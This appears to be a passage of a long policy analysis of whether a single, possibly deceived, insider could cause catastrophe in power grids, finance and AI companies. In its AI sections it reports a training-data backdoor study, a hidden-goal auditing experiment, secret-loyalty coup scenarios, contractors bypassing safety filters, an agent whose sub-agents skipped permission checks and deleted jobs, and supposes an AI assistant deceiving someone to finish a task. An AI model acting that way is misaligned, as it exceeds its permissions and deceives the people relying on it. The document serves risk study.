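The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed. That is about 2.5% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout affected. The operators had the authority to do this but did not know they needed to.

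So one well-informed person could probably have prevented the blackout, but that doesn't mean one person could have caused it. FirstEnergy had neglected to trim the trees near its power lines and had not studied how weak its system was around Cleveland. The Midwest ISO, the coordinator that should have spotted the danger, relied on analysis software that lacked important data. An operator who set out to black out the Northeast that morning would have needed most of these failures to be in place already.

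FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate data to AEP and the Midwest ISO all afternoon, so a lie told only to FirstEnergy's control room would have left the neighbours' information intact. The phone calls are less reassuring, because for over an hour the operators trusted their screens over accurate reports from several callers. The Task Force notes that operators also use the phone to replace missing readings with a neighbour's figures. A deceiver who could imitate a familiar colleague would be using a channel that operators already rely on for facts.

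NERC's grid standards were voluntary in 2003 but are now mandatory. Operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, and must tell their coordinator and affected neighbours if their monitoring tools fail for 30 minutes or more. Both rules address what went wrong at FirstEnergy, but they would catch a broken alarm more reliably than a false story told to an operator whose alarms still worked.

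### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout developed much faster. More than 50 million people lost power at 12:33, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official findings. The outage lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) concludes that several weaknesses combined to cause the blackout and that there was no single root cause.

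The immediate problem was high voltage. As voltage rose, power plants disconnected to avoid damage. Those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not help, because it was meant mainly for power shortages, not excess voltage.

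Operators in Spain and France had made one relevant choice in the half hour before, which was to reduce exports and reconnect lines when the grid began to oscillate. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. ENTSO-E's panel found that the operators were following a procedure their two companies had agreed in advance. It would be unfair to call this one person's error, and nothing suggests that anyone had misled them.

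In the last minute, operators had no useful decision left to make. Spain had equipment that could pull the voltage down, but staff had to connect it by hand. About 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest. Like the staff at FirstEnergy, the operators also could not see the most important problem on their grid. The solar trade publication pv magazine reports that they had no live view of the gap between the voltage support the system needed and what power plants were supplying.

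Red Eléctrica's decision the night before not to replace an unavailable generator is a better candidate. The generator had been due to help control voltage. EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that the number of large generators able to control voltage on the day of the blackout was the lowest in recent years. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity for voltage control could have prevented the cascade, so a different decision that evening might have prevented the blackout. But whoever made the decision weakened the grid without starting the collapse, which also required power plants to underperform and disconnect too early.

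Several of those involved have an interest in how the collapse is explained. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) states that the official reports show no act or breach by the company that led to the collapse. According to pv magazine, the panel's report divides responsibility among Red Eléctrica, power plants and the regulations they worked under. The panel had members from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, but experts from Austria and Hungary led it. Its job was not to assign legal liability. The regulator, the CNMC (2026), opened sanction proceedings in April 2026, so it suspects violations but has not necessarily established any.

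Recordings described in Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) show technicians discussing unstable voltage as early as January 2025. According to the official findings, many people and companies had left the grid in a state where small changes could bring it down, and no one person's decision caused the blackout.

### Payments, trades and public statements

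In finance, one person can release a payment, place a trade, or move prices with a public statement. Different people hold these powers, and the ways to undo a mistake also differ.

Large transfers between banks are usually final once they settle, so recovering the money may require the recipient's cooperation or a court order. But banks limit how much one employee can release and often require a second approval for large sums. The known losses are serious for one institution but small for a country. Fraudsters took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup and $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and Citibank accidentally sent nearly $900 million to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. None of these cases left a million people without access to their money.

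Trading mistakes can involve much larger sums. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, began sending unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that no second technician had checked the work. Old code on that server kept placing orders after it should have stopped. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

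Automatic emails about the error had gone out before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. They eventually stopped the orders, but exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight survived because investors put in $400 million within days, and it later merged with a competitor. The losses fell mostly on Knight and its shareholders.

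The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, found that on 2 May 2022 one trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed that figure into the wrong box, creating an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to spread the sales over the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. Stockholm's main share index fell by about 8%, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million.

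The trader had received 711 warning messages but could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and could dismiss them all without reading the rest. Such warnings, like the confirmation prompt in Hawaii, may stop a slip but not an action based on a false belief. A fixed limit that rejects any order above a certain size would stop the order in either case. Citigroup had no such limit for the order as a whole, and the regulator made this one of its main criticisms.

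The most damaging individual traders have worked over months or years. Jérôme Kerviel built up hidden positions of about €50 billion at the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion when it closed them in January 2008. Nick Leeson's concealed losses destroyed Barings, a British bank, in 1995. These cases show how much one person can lose while hiding trades from an employer, but they are weak evidence of how much damage an honest trader could do if deceived into placing a single order.

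### When false news moves prices

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion in value within a few minutes. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices returned to near their earlier level in under ten minutes. Because the post came from a trusted news agency's real account, a reader who checked the account's name would have found nothing wrong.

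On 22 May 2023, social media accounts with paid verification badges spread a fake image, probably AI-generated, of an explosion near the Pentagon. One of the accounts posed as a Bloomberg news feed. CNN reported that the Dow Jones index fell about 80 points, or roughly a quarter of 1%, between 10:06 and 10:10, and had recovered by 10:13. The local fire department didn't post its denial until 10:27, so traders seem to have worked out for themselves that the story was false.

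| Event | Size | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460 million lost | About 45 minutes | Staff stopped the faulty system |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | S&P 500 briefly down about $136 billion | Under 10 minutes | Denials from the agency and the White House |
| Citigroup trades, 2022 | $1.4 billion of shares sold by mistake | About 15 minutes | The trader cancelled the order |
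| Pentagon image, 2023 | Dow briefly down about 80 points | About 7 minutes | Traders found no confirmation |

Knight's error lost the company $460 million, but the $136 billion figure for the false tweet does not measure money lost. It is the fall in price multiplied by every share in the index, including those that nobody sold. The people who lost money were those who sold at the bottom, and the buyers in those trades gained.

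The two false stories were also quick to disprove, because anyone in Washington could see that the White House and the Pentagon were undamaged. A false claim that a bank had hidden losses would take much longer to disprove, and depositors might withdraw their money before then.

The effect of false news also depends on its timing. On 7 April 2025, with markets already in turmoil over new US tariffs, a false report spread that the White House was considering a 90-day pause. American shares gained more than $2 trillion within minutes and lost most of it when the White House denied the report. No AI was needed, because investors were desperate for this news and it was plausible. The president did announce a pause two days later.

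A genuine statement from a powerful official can have more lasting effects than a forgery, because the official cannot call it fake. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Europe, Christine Lagarde, the head of the European Central Bank, told reporters that the bank was "not here to close spreads". Investors took this to mean that it would not help Italy borrow cheaply, and Italy's borrowing costs jumped. She corrected herself in an interview the same day, and within a week the bank announced a huge programme of bond purchases. Lagarde had chosen her words badly, and nobody had deceived her. But if forged evidence led a central banker to say that a sound bank was failing, checking that the statement was authentic would not show that it was false.

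### Applying the four tests

| Post | Can this person act without consent? | Can others stop or undo it? | Likely harm from one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Yes, within one area | Usually, within hours | A local or regional outage |
| Reliability coordinator | Yes, by instructing other companies | Usually, and recipients may refuse unsafe instructions | A wider outage |
| Payments employee | Up to a limit, often with a second approval above it | Often not, once the payment settles | A large loss for one institution |
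| Trader | Yes, within the firm's limits | Unfilled orders yes, completed trades rarely | A large loss for one firm and a brief fall in prices |
| Head of a central bank | Yes, when speaking in public | By correction, though doubts may remain | A sharp market fall |

No documented post in either sector lets one person cause a lasting catastrophe with a single action under ordinary conditions. Many posts easily meet the first two tests but fail the harm test, and usually the reversal test too.

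Even the two blackouts do not clearly meet the threshold of a thousand deaths or a million people without electricity for a week. Power returned to the whole Iberian grid in less than a day. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people, but most had power back within two days, and the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City. An operator who wrongly disconnects one city for an afternoon would fall far short of the threshold. Raising or lowering it would make little difference to who counts as able to cause a catastrophe alone, because no one person's action caused the harm in either blackout.

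This conclusion is based on known cases, and almost all of them were accidents, which happen at random moments. Someone planning a deception could wait for a bad moment. Three conditions in particular would weaken the conclusion.

Grid operators prepare mainly for one major failure at a time, so several errors close together are much more dangerous. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that a broken wire first shut down a major line, and a couple of minutes later an unexpected fall in generation overloaded others. An operator misled during those minutes could do far more damage than on a normal day. Deceiving several control rooms at once would also remove much of the protection that neighbours provide, though the lies would have to agree with one another and with the automatic measurements.

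During a crisis, a normally reversible action can become hard to reverse. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants across Texas as demand for heating rose. Grid operators ordered power cuts that the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication, calls the largest controlled load shed in US history. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for as long as four days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The operators were right to order the cuts, since the Texas grid was within minutes of total collapse. If someone had convinced them to wait by making them think the shortage was easing, the whole state might have lost power in freezing weather, with many power plants unable to restart. Delaying cuts in a crisis like this is the most plausible way for a deceived grid operator to pass the harm test.

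Banks have the same weakness when confidence is low. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank after it announced a loss and a plan to raise money. Regulators closed it the next morning. The news was true, but a convincing lie about a similarly fragile bank might also start a run. That weekend the US government guaranteed all the deposits, and customers could reach their money on Monday. The harm would last a week and affect a million people only if the run spread faster than governments could respond, or if the government was unwilling or unable to help.

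Central control of many devices is the hardest condition to assess, because it lets people outside the usual control rooms affect so much equipment. Small rooftop solar systems contributed to Spain's 2025 blackout when many disconnected at similar voltages. Grid operators could not monitor or control most of these systems. Manufacturers can often update such equipment over the internet, so an engineer who approves a faulty update might affect more power generation than any one control room does.

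On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand. Most of the affected computers were working again within about a week. The incident shows how far one update can reach, but it doesn't show that one employee could send such an update alone, because the fault got through due to an error in the company's automatic checks. Company procedures determine whether one person at a maker of solar equipment or banking software could do so, and those procedures are rarely public.

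## Who can act alone inside AI companies

An AI company, like a maker of solar equipment or security software, can change a product for millions of users at once. Unlike those makers, a few AI companies publish fairly detailed accounts of who is allowed to do what.

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The company writes instructions that the model receives before each conversation, runs filters that block dangerous answers, and keeps its best training methods secret. One person might do harm by copying or releasing the weights, changing a model's instructions, tampering with its training, waiving a safety check, or giving away the methods.

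### Two changes to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction for it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed it after users complained.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the change broke company policy and bypassed the usual review, but did not name the person who made it. The company began publishing Grok's instructions, promised extra checks so that no employee could change them without review,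 and announced a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming individuals. If they are accurate, one employee could change what Grok told the public, regardless of the review rules. The employee in February was much like a deceived insider, except that nobody had deliberately caused the mistake.

xAI undid both changes quickly, and neither came anywhere near causing a catastrophe. Its new checks also had an obvious limit, because review does not stop a bad change that the reviewers approve. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. It did not describe that update as unauthorised.

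### Copying the weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a Mistral model. Neither leak is known to have caused serious harm, but the Mistral case shows that one person with legitimate access can leak a model.

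Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail about how it tries to prevent this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter safeguards that it introduced in May 2025. An employee who needs access to a model's weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. One purpose is to make it less likely that an attacker who takes over a single account can reach the weights.

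The second safeguard limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the files are large, several terabytes according to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. A slow transfer gives security staff time to notice and block it. In 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said it still had to lower the rates enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

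Two-party approval may fail to stop a deceived employee if the second person believes the same false story. The speed limit does not depend on what anyone believes, but it might not stop a transfer that the company itself thought legitimate, such as moving a model to a new data centre. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do, so in 2025 the rules did not cover every case.

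### Which insiders Anthropic leaves out

Companies decide which attackers their security should be able to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), part of its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, divides insiders by their access. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to them or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised protection against basic insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state.

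"Sophisticated" is a misleading word for this group, because it includes even an honest, unskilled junior engineer who can ask for access. Anthropic therefore does not claim to be protected against the employees who have to use the two-party system, though the system may still stop some of them.

The previous version of the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026). The company widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before activating the new safeguards.

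Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the reasons given at the time. The main danger then was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the filters than because someone stole the model. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much.

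That argument holds for a thief who keeps the model or sells it to one buyer, but not for an employee who posts the weights online, because a single upload would give many people an unprotected model. An employee might do this out of conviction, or because someone had persuaded them that the company was hiding something terrible.

In 2025 Anthropic said that protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers was not needed. By February 2026 it was giving a more worrying reason for not having that protection. Its risk report says that defending against them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made.

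Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer lists which attackers are in or out of scope. It commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing protections. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August risk report still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope, and Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet stop the strongest attackers.

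The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The contractors could use the model but did not obtain its weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the route the same day.

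### RAND's security levels and what other companies publish

RAND, an American research organisation, offers a way to compare companies. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each could probably stop:

| Level | Strongest attacker it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
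| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND's scale first includes insiders at level 3. Anthropic's "Level 3" belongs to a different scale. It excludes insiders with access to model weights, so it commits Anthropic to less protection against insiders than RAND's level 3 would.

Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability a model might gain. Its 2025 versions recommended level 2, which is not meant to stop insiders, for models that could help substantially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations are minimums, so Google's actual controls may be stronger.

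OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to stored research weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research network could send data only to approved destinations. Anthropic announced similar controls a year later. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to let only a small number of experts access its most dangerous models. xAI said in its August 2025 framework that it aimed to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", but it is unclear from this how far the company was trying to protect itself from its own staff.

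These documents are better evidence of what companies intend than of what happens when an engineer asks for access. Even Anthropic's August 2026 report is incomplete. It lists ten controls on model weights, but according to ai.rud.is, the public version blacks out caveats to six of them without showing which six.

### Methods that fit into a conversation

All these controls depend on the secret being a large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers methods for improving AI systems instead. These exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and some would fit into a few lines of code. Someone could give one away in a brief conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen.

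No approval rule can prevent researchers from revealing a secret in conversation. They need no permission to answer a question from someone who seems to be a colleague, and by the time anyone notices, the listener already knows the answer. Limits on outgoing data do not help either, because the secret is too small to exceed them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such methods and propose five levels of protection. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know a complete method. The third level adds formal classification and controls on insider risk. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, which would make ordinary research much harder. Dividing knowledge would also limit what a deceiver could learn from any one researcher, though it would not make researchers harder to deceive.

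### Tampering with training

An engineer who can edit a model's training data or code might change how the model behaves, and a small edit can be enough. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The experiment did not show that planting a more dangerous behavior would be as easy.

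Code review is the usual safeguard. In 2025 Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security, and used Claude to help review routine changes. A reviewer may catch a suspicious line of code but has little chance of spotting a bad document among billions. An engineer deceived about where a dataset came from would submit it openly and unknowingly misdescribe it.

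A company can usually undo the damage by going back to an earlier copy of the model, if somebody notices. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, the only one without access to the weights and training data, failed. This suggests a company could find some hidden changes, although the teams knew there was something to look for.

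An engineer can also do damage by accident through AI agents. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own jobs.

### Waiving a safety check

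At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and whether its plans can go ahead. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, before proceeding. Under version 3.4, they should share their decision with both promptly after approving a risk report. The board and the trust must also approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies would create anyway.

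OpenAI's 2025 framework gave the decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, with an internal group advising and a board committee overseeing the decisions. On paper, one person could waive a check at OpenAI, while doing so at Anthropic would take two.

A check can lapse without any decision by an executive. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for all the outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. The lapse covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, and Anthropic did not notice for eleven months.

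Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It also argued that making such a weapon would take weeks of repeated help, not a few answers. Even so, one setting could switch off an important safeguard for a very large group, and a deceiver would need to fool only someone who controlled that setting.

### Are senior executives the least constrained?

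*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that the greatest danger may come from a company's leaders. Seizing power today requires the help of many people, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that could replace those people would remove that obstacle. Leaders could keep the best systems for their own use, or have them trained with a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests. If those systems helped build their successors, the successors might have the same loyalty.

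Ordinary security does little about this because it is meant to stop people from exceeding their authority, and an executive may already have the authority or be able to grant it. Researchers who work on AI integrity, or protecting models from hidden tampering, therefore want checks that also apply to a company's leaders. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that companies restrict all insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", once AI can automate the work of top research teams. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

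Proposed reporting rules have a similar gap. Anthropic (2026) suggested in June that the law should treat an "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. A change approved by a chief executive would arguably fall outside this definition because it was authorised, and a deceived engineer's change would fall outside it because it was not malicious.

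Executives rarely have the passwords or the skill to alter a model themselves, so they need engineers, who may refuse or report them. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees. The need for engineers' help is a real obstacle today, but it gets weaker as AI takes over more of their work.

Boards can also dismiss executives, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023 when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees can therefore have more power than a board, though in this case they used it to restore an executive.

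Companies can also constrain executives too much, because someone has to be able to withdraw a dangerous model at any hour. That is a good reason to let one person switch a model off, but it doesn't justify letting one person release a model or secretly retrain it.

The argument about executives is persuasive for future AI systems, but most of the evidence comes from experiments and reasoning about what such systems could do. It also assumes that the executive wants power, but a deceived executive might want only to protect the public. For example, forged evidence that a rival was about to release something dangerous might persuade a chief executive to skip a safety test, and staff who saw the same evidence might well help.

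### Would the harm be catastrophic?

| Action | Who might do it alone | Who or what could stop it | Can the company undo it? | Would it pass the harm test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a model's instructions | An engineer who gets around review | Reviewers, or users who notice | Yes, usually within hours | No, on the known cases |
| Copy or release weights | Anyone with access, if no second approval is needed | A second approver, or limits on outgoing data | No, once the weights are public | Possibly, for the most capable models |
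| Tamper with training | An engineer with access to data or code | Reviewers and later audits | Usually, if someone notices | Not without further steps |
| Waive a safety check | An executive, or whoever controls the setting | A second decision-maker or the board | The check, but not answers already given | Unlikely |
| Disclose key methods | Any researcher who knows them | Almost nobody | No | No, because the harm depends on what others build |

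Releasing a model's weights is the hardest case because someone with a copy could run the model without the company's filters, and no one could take the copy back. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5 model to invited users because of its hacking ability. Fable 5, the version on general sale, has the same weights but broader filters.

For a leak to pass the harm test, somebody else would have to use the model to build a weapon or carry out a very large cyberattack. With enough users, one of them would probably try, but success is much less certain. The blogger considers GLM 5.3, a freely available model, equally capable. If that is right, a leak would add little to the danger.

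No job at an AI company clearly passes all four tests today. The closest is one that lets an employee release a leading model's weights without a second person's approval. That job would pass if the model could do most of the work of a mass-casualty attack and no comparable model were already public.

This conclusion depends more on the threshold for catastrophe than the conclusion about grids and banks did. SB 53, a California law on advanced AI passed in 2025, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One major cyberattack carried out with help from a leaked model could plausibly meet that threshold.

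## Forged orders, forged evidence and manipulation

Someone could use a single point of authority without holding the post by forging the holder's orders, misleading the holder about the facts, or manipulating their wishes and fears until the action seemed right to them.

A forged order exploits a subordinate's obedience. Soldiers, technicians and payments clerks carry out most instructions without asking for reasons, because an organisation would barely function if its staff questioned everything. The forger only has to imitate the boss convincingly, without inventing events to justify the order, and the boss may not find out until afterwards.

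Forged evidence exploits a decision-maker's judgment. Being careful only partly protects against it, because a careful person should change their mind when the evidence changes. Forged evidence can also stop someone from acting. Scientists showed in 2021 that software could simulate satellite images, and the online magazine Coda Story suggests that someone might hide a real attack behind fake images of "peace and quiet".

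Manipulation changes what a person wants or fears, usually over weeks or months, by means that would stop working if the person noticed them. An adviser who argues openly for a war may also change a president's mind, but the president knows who is arguing and why. A manipulator might befriend an AI engineer online and keep sending selected stories, possibly all true, about companies hiding dangers, until the engineer felt a duty to leak a model's weights.

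| | Forged order | Forged evidence | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it exploits | Obedience | Judgment | Wishes and fears |
| Usual target | Someone who carries out orders | Someone who decides | Either |
| Time it takes | Minutes | Minutes to days | Weeks or longer |
| Is the resulting order genuine? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What might expose it | Checking who sent it | Checking the facts with a separate source | A colleague who notices the change, or learns who is behind it |

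The same fake can be a forged order to one audience and forged evidence to another. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) mentions a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and another of Vladimir Putin declaring full mobilisation. The Zelensky video was a forged order to Ukrainian soldiers, while the Putin video would have been forged evidence to a foreign government that Russia was escalating. A deceiver can also combine methods in one call, as the fake supervisor does with the control-room operator. The request for emergency action is a forged order, but the fabricated readings could still deceive an operator who refused phone orders and checked the data instead.

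### Who might try

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that governments and criminals already use deepfakes against targets in almost every part of society. A state has the money, patience and intelligence files to attempt any of the three methods. But it rarely has a reason to convince a nuclear-armed enemy that an attack has begun, because the retaliation would fall on its own cities. The exception is a state that wants to start a war between two rivals, which Cold War strategists called a catalytic war. A state planning a real attack would instead want everything to look calm.

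Criminals mostly want money, so they would naturally forge an order to someone who can release a payment. Few would gain from a catastrophe, though a fraudster betting on falling share prices might fake evidence of a bank's losses and start a run that went much further than intended.

Of the people who might deceive the target, a colleague needs AI least, because they already know which supervisor the target trusts and what a normal message looks like. The colleague may even mean well, like an officer who exaggerates a report because a leader seems too slow to act.

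An AI system could also deceive someone without being asked to, if a false message were an effective way to complete its task. An AI assistant may already have access to the target's email and calendar, which would give it much of the information a colleague has. Deception differs from the kind of error Dumbacher warns about, in which AI used to interpret warning data might "hallucinate" an attack that isn't there. Such an error could be just as dangerous at first, but the false report would not change in response to people's questions.

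AI probably makes the most difference to people who could not have attempted any of this before. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026), Stanford researcher Herbert Lin argued that language models take far less expertise to use than older ways of producing false content, so more people could use them to deceive.

### What knowledge of the target can add

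A deceiver who knows the target can choose a channel the target trusts. An official is less likely to suspect a message on the app they use with close colleagues than an email from outside. The biggest advantage may be that only the official sees the message, whereas thousands of strangers can look for mistakes in a fake that spreads in public, as traders did with the image of an explosion at the Pentagon.

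A deceiver who knows the shift pattern can call when the experienced supervisor is off duty. They can also call during a real emergency, when an urgent request seems normal. Using a trusted name also helps, because people often judge a claim by who appears to make it.

A deceiver can also fit the false story to what the target already believes. Petrov later said he doubted the Soviet warning partly because he expected a real American attack to begin with more than five missiles. Someone who knew this and controlled his screen would have shown him hundreds of missiles.

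Experiments are needed to show how much these advantages help in practice. They also have a drawback, because a detailed lie gives the target more chances to find a mistake than a vague one does. As an invented example, suppose a forger gets each detail right 95% of the time and the errors are independent. A message with three checkable details then has an 86% chance of containing no mistake, and the chance falls to 60% with ten.

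Small mistakes have exposed several fakes about the 2026 conflict with Iran. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact noticed misplaced deck markings in a video of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Digital Journal carried a report on a fake satellite image that had gibberish instead of coordinates. But these fakes were public, and specialists had time to examine them. Someone with two minutes to decide probably wouldn't check deck markings, and better tools will make fewer such mistakes. Mistakes about the target's own life may remain useful clues for longer, because a forger has to find out the facts before imitating them, and some, such as a supervisor's private nickname for a substation, are not in any public data.

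### Two arguments about nuclear escalation

Lin's argument is more about all the information that reaches a government during a crisis than about any single fake. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) quotes Lin's main claim that AI could make nuclear escalation more likely by amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts, shortening the time for decisions, and exploiting weaknesses in the people and institutions that control the weapons.

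Someone can overload analysts by releasing many plausible fakes, such as deepfakes, invented eyewitness accounts and altered satellite data. Analysts have to check each one because it might be real. This takes hours they needed for other work, so leaders receive their assessment later, have less time to think about it and rely more on first impressions. The delay occurs even if analysts catch every fake.

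Lin also makes a stronger claim, quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), that synthetic content often has "more impact than traditional intelligence" on early assessments and crisis briefings. He says this is because the content is tailored, produced in bulk, and designed around the weaknesses of warning systems and the people who run them. False information about an unlikely event could therefore lead to a very grave decision.

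He illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios involving Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). These settings make sense because each involves real military activity that one side could misread, so a fake would only have to supply a false explanation for it. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for an attack, although historians disagree about how seriously Moscow took the idea. In a similar situation today, a forged recording of a NATO general might convince Russian officials that the exercise was cover for an attack.

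The argument about overload is more convincing than the one about impact because it assumes only a high volume of content and analysts who do their jobs. The claim about impact goes further than the evidence. Synthetic content has not decided the outcome of any known nuclear crisis, and a hypothetical scenario can show that it could lead to war, but not how likely that is.

Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worries more about what reaches the president personally. Dumbacher writes that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and that misleading a president "for even a few minutes" could be disastrous. Information on a phone also reaches a president without going through the officers and civil servants who normally decide what to pass on and how to present it.

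Those officers and civil servants are exposed too. Dumbacher writes that they might confirm a warning by checking satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, and accounts from the ground in social media and foreign news. A forger would struggle to alter the satellite data but could easily add false material to the other sources. A fake could mislead without imitating a launch. In Dumbacher's examples, a deepfake leads an American leader to mistake a real Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a real Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on US allies.

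Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects adversaries to try something similar. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he says they could fabricate statements by leaders in a crisis, or aim tailored disinformation at the indicators that governments watch for signs of attack.

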